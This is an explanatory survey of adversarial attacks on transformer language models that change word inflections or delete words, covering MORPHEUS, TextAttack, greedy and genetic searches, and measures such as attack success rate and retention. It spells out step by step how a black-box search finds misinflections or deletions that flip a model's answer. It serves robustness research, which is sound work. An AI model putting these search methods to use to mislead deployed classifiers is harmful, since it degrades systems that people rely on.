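# Changing inflections and deleting words as attacks on transformer language models and as training data for them

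## The two edits and how a model's response to them is measured

Changing a word's grammatical ending and deleting a word are among the smallest possible edits to a sentence. Researchers use both to provoke errors in language models, to create training data that reduces those errors, and to test how much a model's answers depend on grammar. Most of this work concerns BERT, a model Google released in 2018, and its close relatives. Studies from 2025 and 2026 have extended parts of it to large language models, the systems behind current chatbots.

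### Endings and word classes

An inflection is a change in a word's form that marks number, tense, person or degree, as in *team* and *teams*, *return* and *returned*, or *slow* and *slower*. All inflections of a word share one dictionary form, called the lemma or base form, so *returns*, *returned* and *returning* have the lemma *return*. Words also belong to classes, or parts of speech, such as nouns, verbs and determiners (*the*, *a*, *this*). The class matters for re-inflection because many English spellings belong to more than one. The noun *duck* has only the plural *ducks*, while the verb *duck* also has *ducked* and *ducking*, so replacing the noun with *ducked* would change its class as well as its ending. In *It's Morphin' Time! Combating Linguistic Discrimination with Inflectional Perturbations*, Tan, Joty and colleagues (2020) therefore restricted MORPHEUS, their program for finding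 harmful inflections, to forms of the word's own class.

A broader division separates content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) from function words such as *the*, *of*, *not* and *is*. *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning* (Yang, Getz and Wilcox, 2026) describes function words as a closed class, meaning that speakers rarely add to it. Its members are very frequent and contribute little meaning but much grammatical information. In all 186 languages of the paper's corpus study, a small number of function words made up a disproportionate share of the text. The paper's English list has 116 function words. Removing them from "a dog is happily chasing another dog in the garden" leaves "dog happily chasing dog garden", which keeps the topic but no longer marks the garden as the place of the chase. *The Changing Geometry of Grammar* (2026) draws the distinction by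 noting that *garden* denotes a garden on its own, whereas *in* has next to no meaning until it connects other words. Linguists dispute the exact boundary. Yang and colleagues, for instance, left pronouns off their list because a missing pronoun often means a missing subject or object.

### The models and the tasks

BERT and today's large language models are transformers, a type of neural network that processes text in pieces called subwords. A program called a tokenizer splits the text using a fixed list of pieces, which its developers compiled from frequent letter sequences in a large body of text. It usually keeps common word forms whole and breaks rare ones into several pieces. The network represents each piece as a list of numbers and updates each list, layer by layer, using the others. A wrong ending can therefore give the network a different piece, or more pieces, where a human reader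 sees a familiar word with a small mistake.

BERT's developers pre-trained it by hiding some of the subwords in ordinary text and adjusting the network until it predicted them well from the words on both sides. This needs no human labels, and it pushes the network to learn which endings and small words fit where. Fine-tuning continues the training on labelled examples of one task, such as reviews that people have marked as positive or negative. A perturbation is any small, rule-governed edit to the input, and adversarial fine-tuning uses a mixture of clean and perturbed examples. Unlike BERT, large language models mostly learn to predict the next subword, and users usually state the task in a written instruction rather than fine-tuning the model.

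Four English datasets recur in this research. MNLI and SST-2 also belong to GLUE, a widely used collection of language tasks.

- MNLI has 433,000 sentence pairs from ten genres of writing and speech. The task is natural language inference (NLI): deciding whether a premise entails, contradicts or leaves open a hypothesis.
- ANLI poses the same task, but annotators wrote its hypotheses, over three rounds, specifically to mislead BERT and its stronger variant RoBERTa.
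- SQuAD 2.0 has over 100,000 questions whose answers are stretches of a Wikipedia passage, and 50,000 more that the passage leaves unanswered, where the correct output is "no answer".
- SST-2 asks whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative.

### One sentence under both edits

The following invented review sentence shows why the two edits need different handling.

| Edit | Result | Correct label |
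|---|---|---|
| None | The sequel does not disappoint the fans of the book. | Positive |
| Wrong verb ending | The sequel does not disappointed the fans of the book. | Positive |
| *The* deleted | Sequel does not disappoint the fans of the book. | Positive |
| *Not* deleted | The sequel does disappoint the fans of the book. | Negative |

The two ungrammatical versions keep their label, while the version that reverses it is grammatically correct. A grammar checker would therefore flag only the edits that leave the label unchanged.

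Re-inflection usually preserves a sentence's meaning because the lemma and its position stay the same, but there are exceptions. "The dancers fell" entails "More than one person fell", and "The dancer fell" does not. Deletion is much more likely to change the meaning, so the resulting sentences need to be checked. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations* (2021) reports inspecting 238 sentences by hand to obtain 200 usable ones after deleting one word from each sentence of a sentiment dataset. With four deletions per sentence, the number inspected rose to 452, so fewer than half were usable.

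An easier precaution is to protect certain words in advance. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) does this in a test with artificial typing errors, which may alter content words but never *not*, *no*, *never* or *without*. A list of protected words also helps with deletion, but no list is complete. For example, deleting *hardly* from "hardly a triumph" reverses the verdict too.

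### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has edited so that a model errs even though the correct answer has not changed. In an example from *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), a BERT-based classifier rated "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence and "Spotless performance by the actor" negative with 100%. The paper's software library builds every attack from four parts: a goal, such as a wrong label; constraints on what counts as a fair edit; a transformation that proposes edits; and a search method that picks among them. Its transformations include both inflection swaps and word deletions.

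Attacks also differ in the access they require. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022) follows the usual division into white-box attacks, which use the model's internal parameters, and black-box attacks, which don't. A black-box attacker submits edited inputs and observes the outputs, either the answer alone or the scores behind it. This can take many queries, but re-inflection limits the number because an English word usually has fewer than five forms to try.

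Whether a misinflected sentence is a legitimate adversarial example depends on the constraints applied. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, proposed four, which *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) summarises: the edit should preserve the meaning, introduce no grammatical error, keep the text similar character by character, and arouse no suspicion. A wrong ending deliberately breaks the grammar rule. The 2022 paper defends that rule because a grammar checker would easily detect the attack. This is a fair objection if the concern is a malicious attacker, but it has little force against Tan and colleagues, who are concerned with ordinary users. Second-language speakers and speakers of some dialects produce such forms all the time, and a system that mishandles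 these forms fails those users whether or not a checker could flag the sentence.

The rule on meaning is harder to waive, and many published attacks have broken it. When Morris and colleagues tightened the constraints on existing attacks until human judges agreed that meaning and grammar had survived, the success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points. *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) kept only about a tenth of the examples that automatic attacks generated. Some 60 to 80% were removed before annotation because they failed to fool other models or altered too many words. Annotators disagreed about 30 to 40% of the remaining examples and gave a new label to another 20 to 30%, so at least half of the examples they saw had one of these problems. The paper's abstract overstates the case by attributing all the discarded examples to changed meanings and misled annotators.

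### What an error shows, and what a stable answer shows

A model can make two opposite errors after an edit. Oversensitivity means changing the answer when the edit leaves the correct answer unchanged, as with *spotless*. Undersensitivity means keeping the answer, or the confidence in it, when the edit has removed the reason for it. Niu and Bansal (2018), in *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, built a set of edits to test for each error and called the sets "Should-Not-Change" and "Should-Change". Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models*, apply the distinction to large language models by separating consistency under perturbation from correctness on inputs whose right answer has changed.

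*Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension* (Welbl, Minervini and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of undersensitivity. A BERT model fine-tuned on SQuAD 2.0 was given a passage about a Spanish attack on Fort Caroline and asked what the fort was renamed afterwards. It correctly answered "San Mateo" with 98% probability. When the researchers replaced "Fort Caroline" in the question with "Robert Oppenheimer", the model gave the same answer with 99% probability. Tests of this type also need a check on meaning, this time to confirm that the edit changed the correct answer. When Welbl and colleagues swapped words for others of the same word class and inspected a sample of apparent successes, the old answer was still correct for 15% of the new questions.

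Surface form here means which words occur in a text, with which endings and in which order. Grammatical structure is the set of relations that the text expresses, for example that *sequel* is the subject of *disappoint*, that *fans* is its object, and that *not* reverses the verb. A classifier might label the review sentence positive by using those relations, or because *not* and *disappoint* often occur together in favourable reviews. Both methods lead to the same label on unedited text, and an edit is meant to make them lead to different labels.

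An error after a harmless edit shows that the model's answer depended on an ending or a small word that a human reader would have passed over, but not that the model lacks grammar. A model that uses subject-verb agreement to work out who did what is more easily misled by false agreement than one that ignores endings. A program that only reduces words to their lemmas and counts them has no grammar, but re-inflection cannot change its output.

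If a model's answer stays the same after an edit removes the grounds for it, this suggests that something else was enough to produce the answer. Often this is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in a dataset without being the reason the label is correct. The people who wrote MNLI's hypotheses often used negation when they needed a contradiction, so the word *not* in a hypothesis predicts "contradiction" whatever the premise. *NLI Data Sanity Check* (Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues, 2021) therefore treated high scores on badly damaged text as evidence about the dataset. A model may also have learned a fact in pre-training and so not need the passage that states it. In either case, the model might still be able to use grammar if it had nothing else to rely on.

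Heavy deletion can also make it unclear how a model, or even a good reader, should answer, as when only "sequel disappoint fans" is left of the review. Welbl and colleagues substituted words instead of deleting them partly for this reason.

### The measures

The attack success rate counts only inputs that the model answered correctly before the attack:

attack success rate = 100 × (correct answers that the attack turns into errors) / (correct answers before the attack)

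If a model classifies 900 of 1,000 reviews correctly and an attack makes it misclassify 450 of those, the attack's success rate is 50%. This rate means little without a check that the edited text keeps its original meaning. In tests on SST-2 by Wang and colleagues, the synonym-swapping attack TextFooler had a success rate of 95%, but only 9% when they counted just the examples that passed all their filters.

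The relative drop, which Tan and colleagues report for MORPHEUS, compares scores on whole datasets:

relative drop = 100 × (clean score − perturbed score) / clean score

This measure works for any score, including the F1 score customary for SQuAD, which gives partial credit when a predicted answer overlaps with the correct one. Its weakness is that it assumes a model with no useful information would score zero. A model that guesses at random among MNLI's three labels still gets a third of the examples right, so even losing all useful information would not produce a drop of 100%.

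Retention, written R, corrects for this. In the form that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, use, it is the share of above-chance performance that survives the perturbation:

R = 100 × (perturbed − chance) / (clean − chance)

Chance accuracy is 1/k for a task with k labels. An R of 100 means no loss, 0 means accuracy has fallen to chance, and a negative value means it is below chance. Suppose a model scores 93.3% on clean MNLI, where chance is 33.3%, and 63.3% after some deletion. Then R = 100 × (63.3 − 33.3) / (93.3 − 33.3) = 50. The model has lost half of its above-chance accuracy, although its total accuracy fell by only 32% in relative terms. The same scores on SST-2, where chance is 50%, would give an R of 31.

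R can still mislead if the model develops a bias towards one answer. After Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed all nouns, one large language model, Muse Glimmer 30B, gave the same label to between 96 and 99% of the items in MNLI and two other test sets. Such a model may still score a label higher when it is correct, but not high enough to choose it. The researchers therefore averaged the model's score for each label over all the perturbed items, subtracted that average from the label's score on every item, and took the label with the highest result as the answer. This centring removes a constant preference without using the correct labels, and the accuracy of the resulting answers is called "centred accuracy". For DeepSeek-V4-Pro on MNLI without nouns, centring raised R from 22 to 49. The correction requires the model's label scores, which some commercial models do not provide.

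### Worst-case and average-case tests

A single sentence can be edited in many ways, so a model's score depends on which edited versions are counted. *Reliability Testing for Natural Language Processing Systems* (Tan, Joty and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes average-case tests, which estimate expected performance over the possible variants of an input, from worst-case tests, which score the model on the most damaging variant. The two scores can differ greatly. For example, if 100 reviews have six misinflected versions each and a model fails on exactly one version of every review, its average-case accuracy is 83% and its worst-case accuracy is zero.

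MORPHEUS and other attacks that search for harmful edits are worst-case tests, while random re-inflection is an average-case test. Word-class ablation, which removes every word of one class from a dataset, also involves no search. It makes one fixed edit per sentence, whether or not another edit would do more harm. An average-case test better measures how well a model serves a typical user, provided that the edits resemble what users write. A worst-case test finds failures that random edits would rarely expose.

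The worst-case score is a lower bound on performance only if the search has covered every variant. Tan and colleagues describe it as a lower bound, but MORPHEUS works through a sentence word by word and keeps the most damaging form at each step, so it can miss a harmful combination. The true worst case may therefore be lower than the reported score. Ruling this out requires a certificate, which is a proof that no edit within a stated limit can change the model's answer on a given input.

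## Attacks that search for harmful inflections

MORPHEUS, which Tan and colleagues presented in July 2020, searches for the wrong endings in a given sentence that do the most damage to a given model's answer. Yin, Long and colleagues ran a wider search in *On the Robustness of Language Encoders against Grammatical Errors* (2020), covering eight types of error that learners of English make. Three of the eight are inflectional, so their study also allows a comparison between wrong endings and other mistakes.

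### How MORPHEUS works

The program tries to solve a maximisation problem:

x′ = argmax L(y, f(x_c))

Here x_c stands for any re-inflected version of the original sentence, f(x_c) for the model's output on it, and y for the correct answer. L is the loss, a number that grows as the output moves away from the correct answer. The adversarial example x′ is the version with the highest loss. MORPHEUS looks for it in these steps:

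1. Split the sentence into words and tag each one with its word class.
2. Go to the first noun, verb or adjective, reduce it to its lemma, and list the lemma's inflections within the same class.
3. Put each form into the sentence, run the model, and keep the form that raises the loss most. If none raises it, keep the original word.
4. Go to the next noun, verb or adjective, leaving the earlier changes in place.
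5. Stop as soon as the model fails completely, which means a score of zero on the task's own measure.
6. If the sentence ends before that happens, run the search again on the reversed sentence, from the last word to the first.

One test question was "When is the suspended team scheduled to return?", and the model correctly answered "2018". The search changed the inflections of three verbs, ending with "When are the suspended team schedule to returned?", and the model then gave "no answer".

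Step 4 matters because the effect of changing one word's ending depends on the other endings in the sentence. Tan and colleagues also tried a parallel version, which picks the most harmful form of each word separately, as if the rest of the sentence were unchanged. This version is faster in principle but was less effective. On answerable questions, it lowered the F1 score of SpanBERT, a variant of BERT trained to predict whole stretches of hidden text, from 88.52 to 74.38, while the sequential version lowered it to 69.47.

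The search takes few queries to the model. If a sentence has six eligible words with four possible forms each, one pass takes 6 × 4 = 24 queries and the reversed pass at most another 24, whereas testing every combination would take 4⁶ = 4,096. With ten such words, each pass takes at most 40 queries, and testing every combination would take more than a million. The first pass misses a wrong ending that does harm only together with another one later in the sentence, but the reversed pass catches some of these cases.

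MORPHEUS is a black-box attack, but it works best when it can compute the loss from the model's output scores. Without those scores, it can use the task's evaluation metric if that metric changes gradually. F1 is a poor guide for question answering because it stays at 1 for most candidate sentences and drops sharply for a few. Until F1 drops, it doesn't show which inflections have brought the model closer to an error.

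### Damage to question answering

Tan and colleagues compared the search with a random baseline that gives every eligible word a random inflection. The scores below are F1 on the answerable questions of SQuAD 2.0. In SQuAD 1.1, the earlier version, every question has an answer in the passage. BiDAF is an older network, used here with GloVe, which gives each word the same representation in every context.

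| Model and training data | Clean | Random inflections | MORPHEUS | Relative drop under MORPHEUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe-BiDAF | 78.67 | 74.00 | 53.94 | 31% |
| BERT, SQuAD 1.1 | 93.14 | 90.90 | 82.79 | 11% |
| SpanBERT, SQuAD 1.1 | 91.88 | 91.61 | 82.86 | 10% |
| BERT, SQuAD 2.0 | 81.19 | 74.13 | 57.47 | 29% |
| SpanBERT, SQuAD 2.0 | 88.52 | 84.88 | 69.47 | 22% |

Random inflections lowered the score of BERT trained on SQuAD 2.0 by 7 points, while inflections found by search lowered it by 24. For the corresponding SpanBERT, the drop from searched inflections was about five times the drop from random ones. Both models would have looked fairly robust if tested only with random errors.

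More surprisingly, BERT's relative drop on the same answerable questions was 11% after training on SQuAD 1.1 and 29% after training on SQuAD 2.0. Only the model trained on SQuAD 2.0 can respond "no answer", and Tan and colleagues concluded that wrong endings make it more likely to do so. The scores on the full dataset fit this explanation, since BERT's score falls less under attack, from 81.52 to 67.24, when the test includes unanswerable questions, for which "no answer" is correct.

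Tan and colleagues suggest a geometrical reason, which they did not test. A model trained on SQuAD 1.1 divides the space of possible inputs among answers only, so an input that shifts a little usually stays in the region of its old answer. Training on SQuAD 2.0 shrinks those regions and may leave "no answer" to fill the gaps between them. A refusal and a false answer both get an F1 score of zero, but the difference matters to users. On another question, about who gave the Viking settlers a common identity, the attack replaced the correct "Rollo" with "almost no foreign settlers", which is worse for the person asking than no answer.

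Pre-training seems to help, judging by the gap between BiDAF and the SQuAD 1.1 versions of BERT and SpanBERT, but the models differ in too many other ways for the comparison to settle the matter. Tan and colleagues credit BERT's exposure to many inflections in many contexts, and perhaps its training to fill in hidden words. In the successful attacks, plural nouns and *-ing* forms, both uncommon in the original questions, were among the inflections whose frequency changed most. The researchers conjectured that the search finds contexts in which the model has rarely seen a given ending.

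An attack on one model can also harm another, but most of the damage is specific to the model attacked. When Tan and colleagues gave BERT, trained on SQuAD 2.0, the sentences that MORPHEUS had found for three other models, its F1 on answerable questions fell to between 69.68 and 72.21. Random inflections lowered it to 74.13, and a direct MORPHEUS attack lowered it to 57.47. Someone who writes *schedule* for *scheduled* out of habit isn't choosing the error to fool a particular model, so the resulting loss will usually be closer to that from random inflections than to that from a direct attack.

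### Translation and inference

On English-to-French news translation, MORPHEUS lowered the score of Transformer-big, a large translation model, from 43.16 to 20.57 BLEU. BLEU measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human reference. The paper reports this as a 56.25% drop, but the drop calculated from its scores is 52%. The score of ConvS2S, a translation model with a different architecture, fell 58%, from 40.83 to 17.31.

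Random inflections alone lowered Transformer-big's BLEU score to 30.41, more than half of the drop that the search caused. In question answering, random inflections accounted for a much smaller share of the drop. A likely reason is that editing the source sentence often changes the correct translation. If *target* becomes *targets*, a faithful French translation also uses a plural, and its BLEU score falls because it no longer matches the reference. A search for inflections that lower BLEU will favour such edits.

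Later results for English-to-German translation support the same conclusion. *Mind Your Inflections!* (Tan, Joty and colleagues, 2020) reported both BLEU and METEOR, a measure that also gives credit when two words are different forms of the same stem. Under MORPHEUS, BLEU fell by about half, from 29.13 to 14.71, while METEOR fell by 17%, from 47.80 to 39.54. The two scales are not directly comparable, but the gap suggests that BLEU exaggerates the harm.

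Some of the failures were nevertheless real and severe. One source sentence was about Israeli warplanes that struck a target in the Syrian port of Latakia. After MORPHEUS changed *struck* to *strikes* and *Fox News* to *Foxes News*, Transformer-big produced a French sentence about Nicolas Sarkozy visiting the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The attack also made Transformer-big return the English text untranslated for 1.4% of the test sentences, and made ConvS2S do so for 3%. Tan and colleagues think this happens because both models use one list of subwords for English and French.

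*Mind Your Inflections!* mainly presents a defence, Base-Inflection Encoding, which gives the model the lemma and the ending as separate symbols. For comparison, it also reports attacks on an undefended BERT, including the first MORPHEUS scores on natural language inference. Accuracy on MNLI fell from 83.44% to 58.70%, and on a second test set, from genres absent from the training data, it fell from 83.59% to 59.75%. BERT therefore kept about 51% of its above-chance accuracy on the first set and 53% on the second. Because the attack searches for errors, it can drive accuracy below the level of random guessing.

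### Errors modelled on learners' essays

MORPHEUS can use any inflection that the dictionary allows, whether or not people make that mistake. Yin and colleagues started from real mistakes in NUCLE, a collection of about 59,800 sentences from student essays at the National University of Singapore, in which annotators had marked and corrected the errors. A typical error is "after he growing up", corrected to "after he grows up".

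They took eight common error labels from NUCLE's 27 and built a confusion set for each, which is a list of words or forms that can replace one another. The set for articles contains *a*, *an*, *the* and an empty symbol, so an edit can also insert or delete an article. For articles, prepositions and linking words, the replacement frequencies follow those in the essays. The set for noun number contains only the singular and the plural.

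The researchers then put errors into clean text, either at random or by search. The random method draws an error type according to its frequency in NUCLE, finds a place in the sentence where it could occur, and draws a replacement from the set. The greedy version of the search deletes each word in turn to measure how much the model's confidence in its answer falls, and ranks the words by that fall. It then goes down the ranking, tries every permitted error on each word and keeps the most harmful, until the answer changes or the budget runs out. This search therefore starts with the words the model depends on most, whereas MORPHEUS goes from left to right.

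Attacks could change up to 15% of the words in a sentence, but the searched attacks changed only about 9% on average. The table gives attack success rates in per cent for two of the five tasks. It includes two older, non-transformer models, ELMo and InferSent. RoBERTa has BERT's architecture but was pre-trained on ten times as much text.

| Model | MNLI, random | MNLI, greedy | SST-2, random | SST-2, greedy | SST-2, genetic |
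|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InferSent | 8.3 | 36.5 | 5.8 | 43.4 | 59.9 |
| ELMo | 7.8 | 29.6 | 4.6 | 37.6 | 59.3 |
| BERT | 6.6 | 28.8 | 4.7 | 33.5 | 58.5 |
| RoBERTa | 5.7 | 20.7 | 3.5 | 31.1 | 56.4 |

Random errors did little harm, even though they altered more words than the greedy search did. On SST-2 they altered 14% of the words and changed 4.7% of BERT's correct answers, while the greedy search altered 8% and changed 33.5%. In NUCLE, about 6% of the words in a sentence with errors are wrong, so the random condition had a higher error rate than ordinary learner writing.

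The last column gives results for a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of 60 edited sentences and repeatedly combines and alters the most damaging ones. It succeeded against BERT on SST-2 far more often than the greedy search did, while changing roughly the same share of words. Beam search, which keeps the five best partial solutions instead of one, had a success rate of only 34.3%. Greedy searches can evidently miss much of the possible damage, and MORPHEUS is also greedy. How much MORPHEUS misses is unknown, because Yin and colleagues' searches could combine more types of edit than MORPHEUS can.

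RoBERTa was the most robust of the four models, and Yin and colleagues speculate that the additional text is the reason. Each model's success rate counts only the sentences that model had classified correctly, so the rates can cover different sentences. The ranking stayed the same when they compared the models only on sentences that all of them had classified correctly. On MRPC, where the task is to decide whether two sentences are paraphrases, the greedy attack succeeded against 14.4% of RoBERTa's answers, 22.1% of BERT's and 46.8% of ELMo's. On SST-2 the rates were closer, at 28.2%, 30.0% and 33.9% respectively.

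### Wrong endings compared with other errors

These success rates cover all eight error types together. To find out which did the most harm, Yin and colleagues counted how often each type occurred in successful greedy attacks. The table sums their counts for MRPC, MNLI and SST-2.

| Error type | Inflectional? | Permitted replacements | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word choice | No | Ten synonyms | 1,455 | 1,031 |
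| Subject-verb agreement | Yes | With or without third-person *-s* | 678 | 502 |
| Article or determiner | No | *a*, *an*, *the*, nothing | 295 | 263 |
| Verb form | Yes | Present, past, progressive, perfect | 265 | 360 |
| Preposition | No | 30 or so prepositions, nothing | 230 | 161 |
| Noun number | Yes | Singular or plural | 155 | 100 |
| Linking word | No | *and*, *but*, *so* and others, nothing | 100 | 61 |
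| Word order | No | Adverb and its neighbour swapped | 90 | 71 |

The three inflectional types make up 34% of the edits against BERT and 38% of those against RoBERTa. Word choice is the most common type of edit and subject-verb agreement the second most common, for both models on all three datasets.

The counts depend on how many edits each error type lets the search try, as well as on how harmful those edits are, though Yin and colleagues read them as a ranking of harmfulness. Word choice offers up to ten replacements for a word, while agreement offers one, and only for verbs in the present tense. Agreement still ranks second, so it looks more harmful per attempt than its total suggests. Agreement errors also appear four to five times as often as noun number errors, even though both edits usually just add or remove an *-s*, so a misplaced *-s* seems to be more harmful to these models on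 a verb than on a noun.

Many successful attacks combined different types of edit. In one paraphrase example, the edited sentence had *workweek* for *week*, *liken* for *compared* and *Junes 15* for *June 15*. Only the last is purely a wrong ending, so the study's overall success rates don't measure the effect of inflection alone. The 28.8% success rate against BERT on MNLI happens to be close to the share of correct answers that MORPHEUS turned wrong on the same dataset, about 30%, but MORPHEUS could change any number of words and could change only their inflections.

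### Whether the edited sentences are fair

Tan and colleagues asked crowd workers to check that the edited sentences were plausible and had kept their meaning. They chose 130 examples per dataset, each of which had lowered the model's score by more than 50 points of F1 or 15 points of BLEU. Three workers per example judged who could have written the edited sentence (a native speaker, an experienced second-language speaker, a beginner or no human) and how likely it was to mean the same as the original. One group of workers was open to people of any background, and the other consisted of native speakers of US English. The table shows the share of ratings in per cent.

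| Rating | Questions, open group | Questions, native group | News, open group | News, native group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A human could have written it | 94 | 86 | 96 | 91 |
| A native or experienced speaker could have | 76 | 54 | 85 | 68 |
| Same meaning at least "somewhat likely" | 93 | 84 | 94 | 89 |
| Same meaning at least "likely" | 70 | 73 | 75 | 81 |

The paper's headline figures, about 95% for plausibility and 92% for meaning, come from the open group. Tan and colleagues suggest that non-native raters know such errors from experience and are more forgiving of them. That would explain the first two rows, but the ratings for meaning are mixed. Native raters chose the bottom half of the scale more often, but they also chose "highly likely" much more often. If "somewhat likely" does not count as agreement, native raters are the more favourable group.

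The second row is the most important for the argument about fairness to second-language speakers. Native raters thought that a native or experienced speaker could have written only 54% of the damaging questions. They attributed most of the rest to beginners, and 14% to no human. The raters saw the original sentence next to the edited one, which makes errors easier to spot, and the researchers report no ratings of unedited sentences for comparison.

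In 48% of the implausible examples, *am* or *been* replaced *is* or *are*. *Be* has eight forms, about twice as many as most verbs, and occurs in a large share of English sentences, so the search has more chances to change it than any other word. Few people at any level of English proficiency write "when been the team scheduled". Tan and colleagues acknowledge that MORPHEUS finds the errors that are worst for a model, not the ones that speakers make.

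The version in TextAttack avoids most of these cases because it does not change stopwords, which are very common words that language software often skips. The usual English stopword lists include the forms of *be*, so this version also cannot produce some of the most common real agreement errors, such as "the folks was there". Its default goal is to minimise BLEU, so it attacks translation systems unless the user sets another goal. For both reasons, its scores are not directly comparable with those of 2020.

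Yin and colleagues tested validity on a smaller scale. Two of them labelled 200 sentences from successful greedy attacks on BERT, before and after the edits, and gave both versions the same label in 87.5% of the MNLI examples and 88% of the SST-2 examples. If the attacks that changed the label are excluded, the success rate against BERT falls from 28.8% to about 25% on MNLI and from 33.5% to about 30% on SST-2. The two labellers knew the purpose of the study, and they did not report results separately for each error type. Inflection errors probably preserved the label more often than average, because the substitution sets for some other error types allow edits that clearly change the meaning. The preposition set, for example, includes both *before* and *after*.

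Neither check covers MORPHEUS on natural language inference. Tan and colleagues' raters saw questions and news sentences, where a wrong plural rarely matters much. In MNLI, a wrong plural can change whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, so BERT may have lost some of its 25 points there by giving answers that were correct for the changed sentence.

### Large language models

Very few attacks on large language models search for harmful inflections. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 come close, but most either change inflections without searching for harmful ones or search for harmful changes other than inflections.

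*FACTEVAL* (Mamta and Cocarascu, 2025) tests Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B on fact verification, the task of deciding whether evidence supports or refutes a claim. One of its 16 edits changes a verb's inflection so that it no longer agrees with its subject, as in "One Dance were by Drake". A fixed rule makes this edit, regardless of how the model responds. The paper concludes that such models are brittle, but it bases this on all the edits together, including shuffled words and letters replaced by look-alike symbols.

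*Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* (2025) used TextAttack to search for edits that make one Llama or Qwen model fail while related models still answer correctly. After preliminary screening, its first two experiments used an attack that substitutes words and one that garbles letters. Benchmarks that don't search for harmful edits also usually use misspellings. For example, *LANTERN* (Kodavali and Singh, 2026) introduced typing errors, doubled letters and missing letters into up to half of the words in each question, but no wrong inflectional endings.

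*Unpacking Robustness in Inflectional Languages* (Walkowiak, Klonowski and colleagues, 2025) is the study closest to the subject. It describes a test of how inflection affects robustness to attacks in Polish and English, using parallel texts in inflected and syncretic versions. A syncretic form has one spelling for several grammatical functions, as *sheep* does for singular and plural. Polish suits this test because its nouns have seven cases, which would give a search many more forms to try than in English.

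Other recent work suggests indirectly that grammar is not the weakest point of these models. Lacalamita (2026) rewrote prompts to GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-7B and found that grammatical rewrites barely changed the output, unlike typing errors and rewrites into dialect. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) tested 23 models and found that changes of vocabulary lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by an average of 7.7 points, while changes of sentence structure lowered them by 1.6. On SQuAD the drops were much closer, at 3.4 and 2.7 points of F1. Word choice also came first in Yin and colleagues' counts, although the edits in this paper were meant to preserve the meaning and were not errors.

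Such tests measure average-case performance. In 2020 BERT looked fairly robust to random errors too, but its performance dropped several times as much when a program searched for the worst ones. Whether current models have the same gap is an open question. One obstacle to finding out is that some commercial models return only text. A search guided only by whether the final answer was right faces the same difficulty as one guided by F1.

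## Attacks that delete a few words to change the answer

An attack that re-inflects a sentence has to choose a word and a new form for it. A deletion attack only has to choose the word. Most such attacks rank the words as Yin and colleagues' greedy search did, by how far the probability of the model's current label falls when each one is deleted. This fall is the word's leave-one-out importance:

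importance of w = P(label | whole text) − P(label | text without w)

### Ranking words by leaving them out

Suppose a sentiment classifier gives "The start is slow but the rest is truly wonderful" a 0.90 probability of being positive. The table gives invented probabilities for the same sentence with one word deleted.

| Deleted word | P(positive) afterwards | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| wonderful | 0.30 | 0.60 |
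| but | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| truly | 0.78 | 0.12 |
| rest | 0.86 | 0.04 |
| slow | 0.97 | −0.07 |

A greedy attack deletes the highest-ranked word, checks the label, and continues down the list until the label changes. Here, deleting *wonderful* is enough to change the classifier's label to negative. However, the remaining text, "The start is slow but the rest is truly", contains no praise, so negative is a reasonable answer.

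If the rules protect words that express sentiment, the attack deletes *but* and then *truly*. Suppose the probability falls to 0.46. The label changes again, and this time the classifier is wrong, because "The start is slow the rest is wonderful" is still favourable. Subtracting the two words' importances from 0.90 would have given 0.58, which would not have changed the label. As with wrong endings, the combined effect of several edits can differ from the sum of their separate effects, so the attack has to query the model after every step.

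Ranking the words of a 200-word review takes 200 queries. Finding the smallest set of deletions that changes the label is much harder, because even a 20-word sentence has over a million possible sets. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (*Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, 2016) looked for approximate solutions by training a second network, rewarding it for changing the label and giving larger rewards for fewer deletions. They used it on hotel reviews to explain a classifier's decisions, not to expose errors. If deleting certain phrases changed the predicted rating for the rooms, they took those phrases as the reason for the rating.

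Many later attacks use deletion only to rank words. TextFooler, from *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019), deletes words one at a time to rank them, then puts them back and replaces the most important ones with synonyms. Of the 16 published attacks that Morris and colleagues built into TextAttack, only input reduction removes whole words, and it is designed to keep the label the same. Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021) also found, in *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, that replacement was by far the most popular edit.

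*Fraud's Bargain Attack* (Ni, Sun and Liu, 2023) combines substitution, insertion and deletion to widen the search. Its program converts the importance scores into probabilities and uses them to draw the next position at random, so important words come up more often but not always first. A deletion has only one possible result, whereas a substitution can use any of k candidate words. To avoid proposing the same shortened sentence repeatedly, the program carries out a proposed deletion with a probability of only 1/k, so deletion plays a minor part even in this attack.

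### From adverbs to a learned selector

*Towards Crafting Text Adversarial Samples* (Samanta and Mehta, 2017) describes an early attack that does delete words. It modifies the importance formula for words whose deletion alone changes the label, adding the old label's probability before the deletion to the new label's probability after it. In the example above, *wonderful* would score 0.90 + 0.70 = 1.60. With two labels, such words always rank above the rest. Scoring every word of a long review is slow, so the paper also uses an approximation based on the gradient, the rate at which the model's loss changes with each word. One gradient calculation covers the whole review, but only a white-box attacker can make it.

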